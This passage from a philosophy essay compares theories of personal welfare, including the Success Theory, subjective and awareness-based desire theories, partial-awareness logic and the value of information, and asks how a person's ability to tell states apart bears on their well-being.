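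The Success Theory needs a way to decide which preferences are about a person's own life. Parfit imagines being an exile who can't get any news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, he thinks this isn't bad for him on the Success Theory, even if he wanted to live "the life of someone whose children's lives go well." That wording makes the children's lives sound like a fact about him, but it is a fact about him only in the sense in which Parfit's cutting himself while shaving is a fact about Confucius. (It becomes true of Confucius that he once lived on a planet where this would later happen.)

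In another version, the children's lives go badly partly because of mistakes the exile made in raising them. He wanted very much to be a successful parent and failed, so the Success Theory counts this as bad for him. He knows no more about his children than in the other version, and he can make the same distinctions.

The owner of the copy falls between these cases. If he spent twenty years searching for a Vermeer, he has failed at something he tried to do, as the parent did. If he inherited the picture and only hopes that Vermeer painted it, his preference seems closer to the one about atoms. So two owners of identical copies, with equally good eyesight and the same understanding of forgery, could have different amounts to lose.

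Parfit thinks a Success Theorist should say the same even if the children's lives go wrong only after the parent has died, since death only makes it certain that the parent will never know. Sumner asks when such a harm could occur. After the parent's death there is nobody left to suffer it, and if it occurs earlier, a later event seems to have changed the past. Anyone who agrees with Parfit must accept that a person's welfare can depend on a distinction they can no longer make because they are dead.

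### Believing that one has what one wants

Heathwood rejects Parfit's restriction because he thinks many desires that aren't about our own lives are important too. He proposes instead that a satisfied desire benefits someone only if they are aware that it is satisfied. In the theory he builds from this idea, Subjective Desire Satisfactionism, what matters is the person's belief. A desire adds to welfare if the person believes that they are getting what they want, and it reduces welfare if they believe that they aren't. The stronger the desire, the larger the effect:

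W = (total strength of desires believed satisfied) − (total strength of desires believed frustrated).

Only desires for things wanted for their own sake count, and the person must have the desire and the belief at the same time.

Suppose Clara and Ruth each desire their husband's love with a strength of 10. Each gets 10 units of welfare from believing she is loved. If a friend told Ruth the truth, that her husband does not love her, her welfare would fall from 10 to −10. If the friend told Clara the same thing about her husband and she believed it, her welfare would also fall to −10, even though the claim would be false.

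Heathwood's theory avoids the problem of the stranger, since Parfit never learns of the cure. But if Parfit had cheerfully assumed that the stranger would recover, this belief would have been good for him even if the stranger had died. Heathwood accepts this kind of result. He thinks looking forward to something is good for a person, even if they later change their mind about wanting it. He also holds that pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire, so he regards his theory as both the most plausible form of hedonism and the most plausible desire theory.

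Heathwood's theory has an odd consequence for people who want not to be deceived. Fehige and Wessels argue in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It* that false beliefs can be part of a harm and not just a cause of it, because people want not to have false beliefs. Ruth may want her husband to love her and also want not to be wrong about whether he does. On Heathwood's theory, the second desire starts to reduce her welfare only when she stops being deceived, because while she believes he loves her, she can't also believe that she is wrong about it.

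*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* also requires awareness, but holds that well-being exists only when the mind and the world are related in the right way. Someone benefits if they want something and are aware of having it. This appears to give the answers many people want: Clara benefits from her husband's love, Ruth doesn't benefit from a love that doesn't exist, and Parfit gains nothing from a cure he never hears about.

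This depends on what awareness is. Clara would be just as confident if her husband were pretending, so a sceptic could say that she isn't aware of his love. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1976 that to know something by perception, a person must be able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives, but not from every conceivable one. If skilled impostors are rare, Clara may know that her husband loves her even though she couldn't detect one. Discrimination would then matter to her welfare, but only as far as knowledge requires it. A woman who was much better at telling things apart would gain no more from being loved.

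The table shows what each view implies about Ruth and the stranger, and what it requires for two lives to differ in welfare. The table also includes the view that some things are bad for people whether or not they mind. Parfit calls this an Objective List Theory and mentions being deceived as a possible item on the list.

| View | Is Ruth worse off than Clara? | Does the unknown cure benefit Parfit? | What a difference in welfare requires |
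|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No | No | A difference in how life feels |
| Subjective desire theory | No | No | A distinction in thought and a difference in belief |
| Desire theory with awareness of the facts | Yes | No | A distinction in thought and awareness of what one has |
| Success Theory | Yes | No | A distinction in thought that concerns one's own life |
| Unrestricted desire theory | Yes | Yes | A distinction in thought |
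| Objective list that includes deception | Yes | No | Neither a felt difference nor a distinction in thought |

Hedonism is the view most closely tied to sensory discrimination. If Ruth and Clara see and hear the same things, their husbands give them the same pleasure. On hedonism, whether the painting is original can affect the owner's welfare only if he can see a difference or someone tells him. The Success Theory and the unrestricted theory require only conceptual discrimination. An objective list requires neither kind of discrimination, since a man too confused to understand what deception is could still be worse off for being deceived.

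### Facts a person can't think about

Ruth can't rule out that her husband is pretending, but she understands the possibility. A small child who has no idea of authorship or forgery can't wonder whether a painting is an original, so the child has no preference for originals over copies.

In *Partial Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2018) develop a logic for partial understanding. Their example is a woman shopping for a computer who has read about quantum computers in a magazine. She knows that they can factor whole numbers faster than ordinary computers, but she is unaware of the property that defines them, because she has never heard of the quantum states they depend on. She can still know that some property separates the two kinds of computer.

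Halpern and Piermont compare three assumptions, or axioms, about what such a person values:

- **A1:** She gives two objects the same value if they have exactly the same properties.
- **A2:** She gives them the same value if they match in every property and every concept she is aware of.
- **A3:** She gives them the same value if they match in every property she is aware of, even if she knows that a concept applies to only one of them.

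In symbols, let P(d) be the properties of object d that she is aware of, and C(d) the concepts she is aware of that apply to it. Then A2 states that

if P(d) = P(d′) and C(d) = C(d′), then U(d) = U(d′),

where U is the value she gives to an object. A3 drops the condition about C.

Suppose the only difference she could point to between two computers is that one is a quantum computer. Under A2, she can prefer it because she has the concept, even though she can't explain the difference. Under A3, she must value the two equally. Conceptual discrimination is limited to differences a person can think of, so if the computers differ only in some way that she has neither a property nor a concept for, she must value them equally under both A2 and A3.

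A1 doesn't impose that limit. Halpern and Piermont point out that people sometimes prefer one stock to another without being able to say why. They see others buying the first stock and assume it has some good property they don't know about. But if such a buyer has the concept "other people like it", A2 can explain the preference too.

A concept can also help people get what they want. In another of Halpern and Piermont's examples, a buyer wants a computer only if it has property Q, but neither she nor the seller is aware of Q. Both are aware of another property, P, and of the concept of a quantum computer. The buyer isn't sure which of three things the concept means.

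| Possibility | Has P | Has Q | Counts as a quantum computer | Buyer would want it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |

If the contract promised only a quantum computer, she might get the machine in the third row, where the term means something else. But she can ask for a quantum computer that also has P. Only the machine in the first row fits that description, so she gets a computer with Q without being able to name Q. Halpern and Piermont prove that two parties can write a contract that captures all the gains from trade if A1 and A2 hold and the parties are aware of the same things and consider only finitely many possibilities.

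Ruth can form preferences in the same way. If she wants her marriage to contain nothing that would horrify her, that preference covers deceptions she has never imagined. Griffin's general wish to be better off likewise covers an inheritance he never thought about. A defender of preference-based welfare therefore doesn't have to say that people can be harmed only by things they have specifically considered.

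Some beings lack even a general concept that would serve this purpose. In *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, Philips imagines a child in a remote village in New Guinea who would prefer life on a ranch in Montana if she knew all about it. But she can't prefer it, because she doesn't know what Montana or a ranch is. She might be better off there, but not because the move satisfied a preference she already had.

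Some philosophers would count the preference she would have if she were fully informed, but welfare would then no longer depend on the discriminations she can actually make. Philips objects that such preferences are only hypothetical, and Heathwood denies that satisfying them is necessarily good for someone who doesn't want the result. A defender could instead count the preferences the child would form on the ranch, but that would bring back the doubts about created preferences.

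### What it is worth to tell two states apart

Concepts make it possible to have a preference about a painting's origin, and being able to see that origin would help to satisfy the preference. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a general result about when one source of information is better than another. It implies that, for a single decision maker, a finer partition (one that separates states they previously couldn't tell apart) never lowers the best expected payoff.

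Suppose the art lover hasn't bought the painting yet, and there is a 60% chance that it's an original. The table shows his payoffs.

| | Original (60%) | Copy (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 10 | −10 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

If the buyer can't tell whether the painting is the original or a forgery, he has to choose the same act in both cases. Buying has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, which is better than refusing. If he can tell, he buys only the original, and his expected payoff rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

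In general, let p(s) be the probability of state s, and u(a, s) the payoff of act a in that state. Then

Σₛ p(s) maxₐ u(a, s) ≥ maxₐ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s).

The left side is the expected payoff of someone who knows the state and picks the best act for it. The right side is the highest expected payoff from using a single act in all states. The left side can't be smaller, because a person who knows the state can still choose that single act.

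This supports part of the discrimination model's appeal, since finer discrimination can help someone get more of what they want. But it doesn't support step 3. The four payoffs don't change when the art lover can tell the pictures apart, so his preferences don't change either. He just gets better at satisfying those preferences. The example also doesn't show that he has more to gain overall, because the best possible outcome is 10 in both cases.

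Sometimes the extra discrimination is worth nothing. If owning a copy had a payoff of 1, he would buy the picture either way, and his expected payoff would be 6.4 whether or not he could identify it. Discrimination helps only if it might change what he does. With the earlier payoffs, it may still be too unreliable to help. If he is right with probability q about either picture and buys only those he thinks are originals, his expected payoff is 6q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 4. Always buying gives him an expected payoff of 2, so he does better by discriminating only if he is right more than 60% of the time. At 75%, his expected payoff is 3.5.

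The result can fail when several people respond to the same information, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in 1971. Suppose one farmer's crop succeeds only in wet years and another's only in dry years, and both kinds of year are equally likely. A good crop earns £100,000 and a failed one earns nothing. Each farmer's welfare is the square root of his income in thousands of pounds, so the first £50,000 adds more to his welfare than the second. If they agree in advance to share their income, each gets £50,000 every year, for a welfare of about 7.1. But if both can forecast the weather perfectly before they agree, the farmer who expects a good crop won't share. Each farmer's welfare is then 10 in half of all years and 0 in the other half, an average of 5, so finer discrimination leaves both of them worse off.

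Even for one person, the result assumes that the payoffs don't depend on what the person can tell apart. A hedonist may reject this assumption about the painting. Suppose a copy gives the art lover 10 units of pleasure as long as he thinks it's an original, and none once he can tell it isn't. With a poor eye, he buys the picture and gets 10 units whether or not it's an original, but with a perfect eye he gets them only if it is, so he can expect 6. On Heathwood's theory, Ruth would face a similar loss if she learned to detect her husband's deception. Her welfare would fall from 10 to −10, and she would need new satisfactions worth 20 units to be as well off as before.
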